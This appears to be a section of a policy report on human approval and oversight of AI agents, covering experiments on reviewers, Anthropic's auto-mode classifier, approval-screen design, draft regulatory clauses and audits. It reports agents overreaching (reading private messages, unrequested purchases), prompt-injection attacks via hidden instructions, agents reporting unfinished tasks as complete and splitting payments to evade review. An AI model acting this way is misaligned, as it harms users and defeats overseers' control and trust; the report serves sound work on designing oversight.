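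However, about 77% of the practitioners surveyed said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible if they can recognise the risky requests, which is hard when a prompt hides a command's effects. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

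Based on the interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn about systems that learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow automatically. If she clicked "allow" because she was tired or in a hurry, the system will still treat that approval as her preference.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, with some overlap between the two groups. In most of the 105, therefore, nobody reviewed the action.

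Model errors contributed to more of the reports (168), as did harness failures (218). The collection cannot show how often approval works, because users who refuse a harmful command have little reason to report it.

### A comparison of three permission methods

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three of these methods on 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

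One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. Another had to decide on only ten, including all seven overreaching ones, because an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand and let the other eight run automatically. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

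| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching requests approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

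People asked to approve or deny each action therefore had a detection rate of about 60%. They also denied about 6% of the actions that their tasks required.

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the group that set its own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

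The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when prompted. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Participants could not know in advance what "never" would block, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. A company could avoid part of the problem by having its security staff write firm rules for everyone, though Yan did not test this.

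Under model review, the model sent every overreaching action to a person, and people still approved nearly half of them, which suggests that reducing the number of prompts will not be enough. However, the session had at most 18 prompts, probably too few for approval fatigue to build up, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond after a few hundred.

Yan initially assigned participants at random, but later assigned new recruits only to the own-rules group to even out the group sizes. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, the gap between the own-rules group and the approve-everything group was similar, at 25 points.

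A bigger limitation is that some of the overreach was arguably helpful. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call lowers the approval rate from 40% to 32%. Participants also had no real money or data at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee whose company could lose both.

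### Testing a classifier against people

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic now lets a classifier make most approval decisions. Actions that cannot change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that compares the action with a list of blocked categories and with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to make a bad decision.

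When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, so a person reviews only a small set of exceptions.

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers caught it in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

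People blocked only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding a human check to every action would have raised the combined detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6% and brought back all the prompts.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the pattern Brandwine describes, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts.

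The testers had no stake in the code, so a developer protecting her own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also benefits from the result, because it sells the agent and says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

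The classifier did less well on real mistakes than on staged ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with these rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones. The agent usually tries another approach when an action is blocked, so these false alarms are less of a nuisance than the same number from a human reviewer would be.

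Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of attacks that use instructions hidden in a web page or file to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Simon Willison, an independent developer, called these "big claims" and wrote that he would love to believe them. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had improved it.

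Auto mode became the default for individual and Team subscribers in August 2026. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps and promised to notify Enterprise customers' administrators before changing their default. A major vendor has thus stopped making approval of every action the normal setting. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step back for users who check every action carefully.

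### Showing reviewers the consequences

If people approve bad actions because the prompt tells them too little, a better prompt should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
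|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen would show the user's restriction verbatim and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice lines. The reviewer could open the underlying records to check that statement, and she would decide whether sending the attachment was allowed.

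Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. The adjusted improvement between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, reviewers gave seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two screens.

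The fuller screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when violations are rare. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers refuse safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as before. With the short description, they would stop four or five of the unsafe requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would stop seven or eight unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. A company might accept the extra refusals for transfers of customer data but not for routine emails. In practice the refusal rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a violation become less suspicious.

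The volunteers came from social media, worked without pay and took about 20 minutes. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. They gave reviewers only correct statements of the consequences. A confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that the screen is meant to reduce, and they call testing this a necessary next step.

The software that tracks the consequences can also block actions by itself. In simulated attacks on two small AI models, this cut the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped four of 120 legitimate tasks for each model. But the software relies on a complete record of what the agent did. When the record had gaps and the software blocked every action it could not assess, only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded. Hossain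 and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a human reviewer and listing the missing evidence. The reviewer would then see fewer requests, all of them cases where human judgment could help.

### Asking people about plans and finished work

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of proposed plans. The difference suggests that people think harder when asked about the direction of the work, though a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another method. Approving a plan is only a partial safeguard, because the agent may depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

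A company can also ask for approval after the agent has finished its work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents corrected the problem themselves in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and interrupted the user less. The tests don't show how carefully a busy user would review a long list of changes.

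This method works only for actions that someone can undo. A user can restore a deleted file from a provisional copy, but the file system could not undo a payment, a sent email or an agent's reading of a password. Zhong and colleagues' system therefore still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it isn't.

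The evidence favours requiring individual approval only for actions that are serious and hard to reverse, and showing the reviewer the original instruction and the likely consequence with each request. The evidence on what the approval screen should show is stronger than the evidence on how many requests a reviewer can handle. None of the three experiments followed employees reviewing their own company's agents over weeks, with rare violations and real losses. They therefore don't show whether an accounts clerk who sees five payments a day would stay alert for months or start approving them out of habit by the second week.

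## What an enforceable standard would have to specify

Most existing rules specify when human review must happen and who must arrange it. They give much less detail on what counts as good review and what record of it a company must keep. The table compares the main rules from the earlier sections on the five elements of an enforceable rule.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty-holder | Test of quality | Evidence | Sanction |
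|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A computer alone makes a decision with serious effects | The company that decides | "Meaningful" involvement, as courts and regulators read it | The company must show compliance, in no set form | Fines and orders |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system; prior confirmation only for biometric matches | Provider for design, deployer for staffing | "Effective" oversight and a list of abilities | System logs, which must identify reviewers only for biometrics | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, from December 2027 at the earliest |
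| California privacy regulations | A significant decision "without human involvement" | The business | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | A risk assessment in some cases | Penalties under state privacy law |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that rests mainly on software | The employer | A person corroborates the output | A notice to the employee; the employer bears the burden of proof | $500 per violation, and possible court orders |
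| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on medical grounds | The health insurer | A licensed professional considers the patient's history and circumstances | Open to inspection, but no record of each review | Administrative penalties; a wilful violation is a crime |
| SAFR (Singapore) | The bank's own rules | The bank | None for the reviewer | A tamper-evident log with the time each stage took | None |
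| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's own policy | The certified organisation | Staff follow the company's procedures | An outside audit | Loss of the certificate |

The test of quality is the weakest column in the table, because no rule sets a minimum detection rate. Evidence is the next weakest. SAFR specifies the most useful log but has no sanction. The GDPR has led to an €825 million fine, but it doesn't specify any record of what a reviewer did. A contract could combine all five elements, but it would bind only the parties that sign it.

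The sample clauses below show how a drafter might fill the gaps, both for decisions about people and for actions by AI agents. The figures are examples, and each sector would need its own.

### Which actions need prior approval

A standard would have to specify which actions need human approval, because reviewers asked to approve every action would spend most of their time on routine requests. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests selecting these actions by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. By these criteria, a large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgment, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not. He adds that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls.

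Harm, value and reversibility probably work best as separate triggers. If a company combines them into one score, a low value can cancel out a serious harm. An email that reveals a customer's medical records involves no money, so it might score as minor even though nobody can take it back. Uncertainty is less suitable as a compulsory trigger because it often depends on the AI system's own estimate, and a system that is wrong but reports high confidence would not trigger a review.

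> *The deployer shall ensure that a qualified reviewer approves an action before it takes effect if the action (a) refuses or ends a person's job, credit, insurance or care, (b) discloses confidential data outside the organisation, or (c) pays out more than €10,000 that the organisation cannot reliably recover. The deployer shall add together all payments to the same recipient within seven days.*

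The last sentence stops an agent from avoiding review by splitting a €40,000 payment into five payments of €8,000. The words "before it takes effect" are just as important. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action is just notifying the person, who can no longer prevent it.

### How many reviewers this takes, and what they cost

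Each extra trigger adds to the reviewers' workload. The number of reviewers a company needs is

reviewers = actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review / 60

If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, escalates 10% of them and each review takes two minutes, the company needs 3.3 people reviewing without pause. Nobody can do that for a whole shift, so if each person reviews for 40 minutes of every hour, the company needs five. Keeping five people at work around the clock takes 840 hours a week, or 24 employees on 35-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If a careful review takes ten minutes instead of two, the company needs 120 employees.

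> *The deployer shall base the number of reviewers on the expected volume of cases and on how long a careful review takes in trials. It shall slow the system down when cases arrive faster than its reviewers can handle them.*

Without the second sentence, a software update that doubled the agent's speed would halve the time for each review, even though nobody had decided to shorten it.

Review is also expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running an AI agent that does customer service in a bank. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20 to 25%. Variable costs exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure, and the shares would differ for an agent that writes code, which uses far more tokens.

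On McKinsey's figures, a rule that doubled the time per review would raise the agent's variable costs by 70 to 75%, while halving the share of escalated cases would cut them by 35 to 38%. A company can escalate fewer cases by making its agent more reliable or by loosening its rules so that the agent asks less often, and both save the same amount of money. This is a good reason for a standard to set some minimum triggers itself and not leave them all to the company, as SAFR does.

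McKinsey's estimates suggest that a bank can pay for substantial human oversight of agents and still save money. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs when a bank takes on new customers, and in its example of opening an account, two to four teams of people provide oversight. It estimates that the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work autonomously. That is a fair worry for cheap, routine tasks.

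### What the reviewer must know, see and be able to do

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to study it, permission to step in and a way to change the result. The staffing clause covers time, and a second clause could cover the other three conditions.

> *A person may review an action only if she has passed a test on cases of the same kind. Her screen shall show the proposed action, the original instruction, the likely consequence and at least one relevant source that the AI system did not write. Refusing shall take no more steps than approving.*

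A test on real cases is better than a required number of training hours because it shows whether the reviewer learned anything. The independent source could be the applicant's payslip for a loan recommendation or the supplier's original contract for a payment.

Companies may object to the last sentence because they want reviewers to explain refusals so that engineers can improve the system. They could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, covering both approvals and refusals.

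### Protecting reviewers who object

A reviewer who has the authority to refuse may not use it if refusing would damage her career. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees, and the text CalMatters reproduces covers any action an employee takes to "assist in any manner the enforcement" of the law. A manager punished for calling a dismissal score misleading could argue that the ban protects him. But it seems written mainly for workers who assert their own rights, so a standard should mention reviewers explicitly.

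> *The deployer shall not penalise a reviewer for refusing, delaying or escalating an action in good faith, and shall not rank or pay reviewers by speed or by the share of actions they approve. If it dismisses a reviewer within a year of an objection, it must show that it had an unrelated reason.*

Cigna's monthly speed scorecards would be hard to defend under this clause. An employer would still need a way to deal with a reviewer who refuses everything. It could judge her on a sample of cases that a second expert has re-examined, so that a careless refusal counts against her as much as a careless approval.

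The clause would also have to cover outsourced review. Otherwise, a company could simply replace a contractor whose staff refused too often.

### The least acceptable detection rate

A drafter can derive a minimum detection rate from the number of tolerable errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, ten of them wrong, and the company can accept four wrong payments. It must stop the other six. If its automatic rules escalate eight of the ten to a person, reviewers must catch six of those eight, or 75%. If the rules escalate only five, even a reviewer who caught all five would miss the target. The minimum should therefore apply to the whole process, including the escalation rules.

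It also needs a companion limit on false alarms, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a detection rate of 100%.

> *For each type of action that needs approval, the deployer shall set and justify a minimum share of wrong actions that its controls stop before they take effect, and a maximum share of correct actions that they block. Where an error could cause serious harm, the minimum shall be at least 70%.*

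Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Under this clause, an error that a clerk notices after the payment has gone out counts as a miss.

A floor of 70% would be demanding for people working without other safeguards. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands, and the volunteers with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused about 76% of unsafe requests. A company whose reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers would have to add automatic checks, redesign its approval screen or stop using the agent for that task. A floor of 95% might leave many companies unable to rely on human approval.

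### Fixed rules or required results

Instead of detection rates, a standard could use fixed rules, such as a named approver for each decision or a minimum of two minutes per review. An inspector can check these in an afternoon, but a company can comply with them without catching more errors. For instance, it could lock the "approve" button for two minutes while the reviewer answers email. A minimum time also allocates attention badly. At 100 escalated cases an hour, a two-minute minimum requires 3.3 reviewers, even if most cases need ten seconds and a few need half an hour.

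A required detection rate lets the company choose its method, such as a better screen, fewer cases per person or a second AI model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also favours measuring results, including detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and how well people recover from a failure. A detection rate is harder to measure, though. A seeded-error test can supply known mistakes, but a company that designs its own test may choose easy ones.

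Pan accepts in The Business Times that no single formula shows whether a checkpoint works. He also notes that a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

The best choice probably depends on the task. A detection rate makes sense for checking whether a payment went to the right account, because there is a clear answer. In hiring, there may be no agreed right answer, so a standard may have to rely on fixed rules about what the reviewer sees and how many cases she handles, even though a careless company can satisfy them. Where errors are serious and checkable, a company could follow the fixed rules from the first day and add a detection rate once it has enough data.

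The sanctions should differ too. If a company is fined the moment its detection rate falls below the minimum, it has a reason to test as little as possible.

> *A deployer that misses its minimum rate shall report this within 30 days and suspend the system for that type of action, or add a second reviewer, until it meets the rate. A deployer that has not measured its rate commits a breach.*

Under this clause, a bad result leads to repairs, and the fine is for not looking.

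### When nobody is available or the system acts too fast

Gaube and colleagues call it a "handover" when a person takes over from an AI system that has failed or reached the limits of its competence. The person must understand the situation to take over safely, which is difficult for a manager messaged about a half-finished task at three in the morning.

Most actions can wait until a reviewer has had time to look at them. A supplier, for example, can be paid the next day. But waiting is not always the safer choice. If an agent detects suspicious card payments at night and does nothing until a reviewer arrives, a thief may empty the account. Freezing the card could leave the customer stranded, but the reviewer can unfreeze it in the morning.

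> *If no qualified reviewer decides in time, the action shall not take effect. The deployer may instead apply a reversible emergency measure that it has defined in advance. The measure shall end after 24 hours unless a reviewer confirms it.*

The time limit prevents a temporary block from becoming permanent because nobody looked at it.

Other systems act too fast for anyone to approve each step. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stop buttons and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, especially when their actions are irreversible. Suppose a trading agent makes 50 trades a second, and each could lose €100. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to notice the problem and press stop could let it lose €150,000. An automatic circuit breaker set to trip at €5,000 in losses could halt the agent after one second. JPMorgan Chase lists circuit breakers and human override among the practices it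 has identified for governing agents.

> *Where a system acts faster than a person can intervene, the deployer shall set the largest loss it may cause without approval. The provider shall build in an automatic stop at that limit, and only a qualified person may restart the system.*

### Setting limits before the agent acts

The circuit breaker is a simple way for a person to exercise control in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general approach in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of an agent, while checking patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. In "anticipatory" oversight, a person sets the terms on which the agent works, lets it run, inspects what it did and then revises the terms.

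She writes these terms into a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand over to a person. Prior approval still has a place, because the handover conditions determine which actions need it.

Their main example is a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. Over a week, the agent declines various meetings, each for a sensible reason, but it mostly turns away students, who tend to ask at short notice. She might have approved every refusal individually. When she looks at the whole week, she realises that she never told the agent how important supervising students is, and she adds this to the agenda.

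IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also pairs limits and permissions set in advance with human oversight. A clause for a standard might read:

> *Before an agent starts work, a named person shall record its purposes, permissions, priorities and handover conditions. She shall examine the pattern of its actions at least once a month and record what she changed and why.*

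A company can produce all these documents without controlling anything. Baum and colleagues accept that anticipatory oversight could end up being done for show, with agendas and inspection records that satisfy a checklist. They also accept that it takes a lot of time and attention, and that a manager without support will fail at it even if the software is sound.

Responsibility is also disputed. Baum and colleagues hold that the person in charge must answer for any harm within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher Shoemaker has argued that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid in the situation. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an opportunity to take precautions earlier. By "answer for" they mean that she owes an explanation, not that she deserves blame, so their argument gives a regulator little basis for fining a careful manager.

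Two limits matter more for companies. The theory assumes one person in charge of the agent, and Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it covers institutions or several people who share oversight, as most companies would need. Current agents may also be too unreliable. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that if agents cannot yet follow limits and leave a record that people can inspect, organisations should postpone high-risk uses that depend on these abilities.

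In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules in advance let through more overreach than people who approved each action. The rule-setters could not inspect the results and revise their rules, so the experiment did not test the full proposal, but it suggests that writing good limits is a skill in itself. Limits also go out of date. Pan observes in The Business Times that agents act faster than people change the policies that govern them.

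Some parts of an agenda are easier to enforce than others. A tester can give the agent a forbidden task and see whether it refuses, or create a handover condition and see whether it stops. It is much harder to test whether an agent gave enough weight to supervising students, since two sensible managers might disagree about how much is enough. A standard could make permissions and handover conditions binding and treat the rest as useful documentation.

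### Who answers when provider and deployer differ

When a harmful action gets through, the deployer can blame the software and the provider can blame the deployer's staff. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures by where they arise. Applied to an agent that pays suppliers, their scheme looks like this:

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The limits were incomplete | Nobody told the agent to escalate new account numbers | Deployer |
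| The software did not apply the limits correctly | A manager lowered the limit to €5,000, but the agent kept using €10,000 | Provider |
| The agent broke the limits | It paid €20,000 without asking | Provider |
| Nobody inspected the results | The monthly log went unread | Deployer, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

More than one row can apply to the same payment. Baum and colleagues argue that the provider and the deployer can then each be fully answerable, with neither's responsibility reduced by the other's fault. They leave open who must pay compensation. For the person harmed, the simplest legal equivalent would be to claim the whole loss from the deployer, because she knows who refused her loan but not who designed the approval screen.

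> *The deployer is liable to the affected person for any failure of review. It may recover its loss from the provider to the extent that the design caused the failure, and the provider shall supply the logs and test results needed to establish this. No contract between them may reduce the affected person's claim.*

This is hard on a small deployer that buys a standard product from a large provider and cannot inspect the design. The duty to supply logs and test results helps, but the deployer would still have to pay the affected person first and then sue the provider to recover the money. A drafter could also let the affected person claim directly against the provider.

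Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda for an agent could count as such a modification. If it did, a company that carefully restricted its agent might take on duties that a careless one avoided. A technical standard could specify that using the provider's own settings is not a modification, but only a court or the legislature could make that reading binding.

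## How compliance could be verified

A bank can adopt every clause in the previous section and still have loan officers who approve whatever the system recommends. An audit can detect this, but the checks that are easiest to carry out reveal the least about how well people review.

Suppose an outside auditor examines the bank's loan desk. The AI system recommends approving or refusing each application, and an officer confirms or overrides the recommendation before the applicant hears anything. Five officers each handle 40 applications a day, so together they handle 10,000 in ten weeks.

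### The audit, step by step

The auditor starts with the written policy, which requires an officer to open the applicant's payslip, compare it with the system's income figure and then decide. He can then compare officers' practice with this policy. Under the ICO's *Human review*, an audit toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, a company should also document how it tests the system's outputs, including the sample size and the target accuracy. If the bank has never measured how often its system is wrong, the auditor can record that gap early. But the policy doesn't prove that officers follow it, and the bank may have written it just before the audit.

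Next he checks access rights, using a copy of the system that cannot contact customers. He logs in with an officer's permissions and tries to override a refusal. This works for loans up to €20,000, but larger loans require a branch manager's code, so officers lack the authority to overturn those refusals even if the policy grants it. He also tries to send a letter without any approval. If the letter goes out, the bank does not have a person in the loop. These checks don't show what officers do on a normal day.

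The logs cover all 10,000 cases. The auditor can compare them with the staff rota and may find that somebody approved 300 files under the name of an officer who was on holiday. He can also look for impossibly short review times, like the average of 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, though a longer time doesn't prove that anyone read the file. He should check refusals separately, because an average over all decisions could hide very quick rejections. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with one click because of a low automated score.

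Interviews can explain what the auditor finds in the logs. If most refusals take ten seconds, the officers may tell him that payslips load slowly or that their manager ranks them by speed. They may also be afraid to overrule the system. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, describes Polish employment offices where a handbook warned staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. The auditor should therefore interview officers without their managers and ask each for a recent case in which they disagreed with the system, so that he can look it up.

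Managers can be sincerely wrong about their own process. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

The auditor then sits beside an officer for a morning. He can see whether she opens the payslip before or after she looks at the recommendation, an order the bank's log doesn't record. People work more carefully when watched, but comparing her pace that morning with the log can still be informative. If she spends nine minutes on each file while he is there and the log shows that she usually spends two, he has learned that a careful review takes roughly nine minutes and that she rarely does one.

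He still doesn't know how many wrong recommendations the officers catch. To find out, he needs either the right answer to each case or a test.

### What a useful record holds

The first steps of the audit go faster if the bank keeps a good record of each review. The record would need at least seven fields.

| Field | What the bank records | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | "Refuse, score 40", the model version and any confidence figure | What the officer was agreeing with |
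| Information available | The documents she could open, and those she did open | Whether she could have noticed an error |
| Identity and authority | Her name, her training and the largest refusal she could overturn that day | Whether she had the power to disagree |
| Time spent | When she opened the file, when she decided and when the letter left | Whether she had time to step in |
| Decision | Confirmed, overridden or passed to a colleague | Patterns by officer and type of loan |
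| Reason | A sentence or two, at least for a random sample | Whether she judged the case or repeated the score |
| Result | Repayment, a successful complaint or a second expert's view | Whether the decision was right |

The bank can add the result months later, but it has to capture some of the other fields at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website, Royce Priem points out that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a reviewer saw or whether she could still intervene. If the bank redesigns its approval screen in March, an auditor in September cannot tell what the officers saw in February. Thokozile Phiri, who started the discussion, has since turned the idea into a trademarked framework, but the point applies to any record-keeping software.

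By keeping such a detailed record, the bank also monitors the officers, and the Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. The bank could reduce this risk by telling officers what it records and why, and by recording agreement in as much detail as disagreement. In the Polish offices, staff who accepted the algorithm's result had no changes to explain.

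### When a log doesn't show that oversight was possible

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy a duty to record events without showing that oversight was possible. For a record to be used to answer a yes-or-no question about specific events, such as whether a person was able to intervene, it must classify the events in the relevant legal terms, which Janssen calls "typing". It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over an action when it happened.

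The earlier log shows a recommendation at 10:02 and a letter at 10:03. To establish whether the officer could have stopped the letter, the auditor needs to know whether it refused credit, whether she had the authority to block it, and whether she had the file in front of her during that minute. If the log lacks these facts, making it tamper-proof or adding more entries of the same kind would not supply them. Janssen concludes that a bare log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty in Article 12, but cannot show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

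This is close to a truism, since no one can use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out. Janssen accepts that his criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain such facts. He plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of detail and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but has not reported any results. For now, the argument is most useful to people who draft logging rules, because it implies that they should decide what question the log will be used to answer before they choose its fields.

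Janssen also stresses that his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A company can falsify a detailed record, and an officer with plenty of time and authority can be bad at her job. He excludes statistical questions, which would include detection rates. The bank could therefore have a record that meets both conditions for every file and still not know how many errors its officers miss.

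Guidance on verification doesn't fill this gap either. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, matched the Act's requirements to methods for checking them. They distinguish controls, such as documentation and governance procedures, from tests, which measure how a system behaves under set conditions. For human oversight they list seven methods:

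- confirming that an operator can take control of the system
- assessing whether operators can supervise it and intervene
- checking that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements
- checking that users can give or withhold consent
- reviewing whether users can set preferences
- confirming that users can switch AI functions on or off
- making sure that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions

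Buscemi and colleagues class all seven oversight methods as controls, but five of their seven methods for technical robustness are tests. One is "chaos engineering", in which engineers inject faults into a system to see how it responds. They list no similar test for the people who oversee the system. An assessor who used only the seven oversight methods could therefore approve the loan desk without learning whether its officers ever notice a wrong income figure. Checking that an override button works is still worthwhile, and Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive.

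### Why the override rate misleads

The bank can calculate the override rate from its log at no extra cost, but the rate doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong. At the rates used earlier, a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a reviewer makes 570 overrides, of which 80 are right. A reviewer who overrides 570 files at random finds about 11 errors, and a very skilled reviewer might find 190 with the same number of overrides.

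| | Typical reviewer | Random overrides | Skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 570 | 570 | 570 |
| Errors caught | 80 | about 11 | 190 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 490 | about 559 | 380 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 610 | about 747 | 390 |

All three have an override rate of 5.7%, so the auditor could not tell them apart by that figure. All three also leave the bank with more wrong decisions than the 200 it would have had without any review.

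An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This inference is convincing over 10,000 files, but if the machine errs on 2% of files, even a perfect reviewer of 50 files would have nothing to correct about 36% of the time.

Frequent corrections do not necessarily indicate good oversight, so Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, suggests combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases. The Dutch draft treats the number of overrides as a starting point for investigation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, near misses, and whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes.

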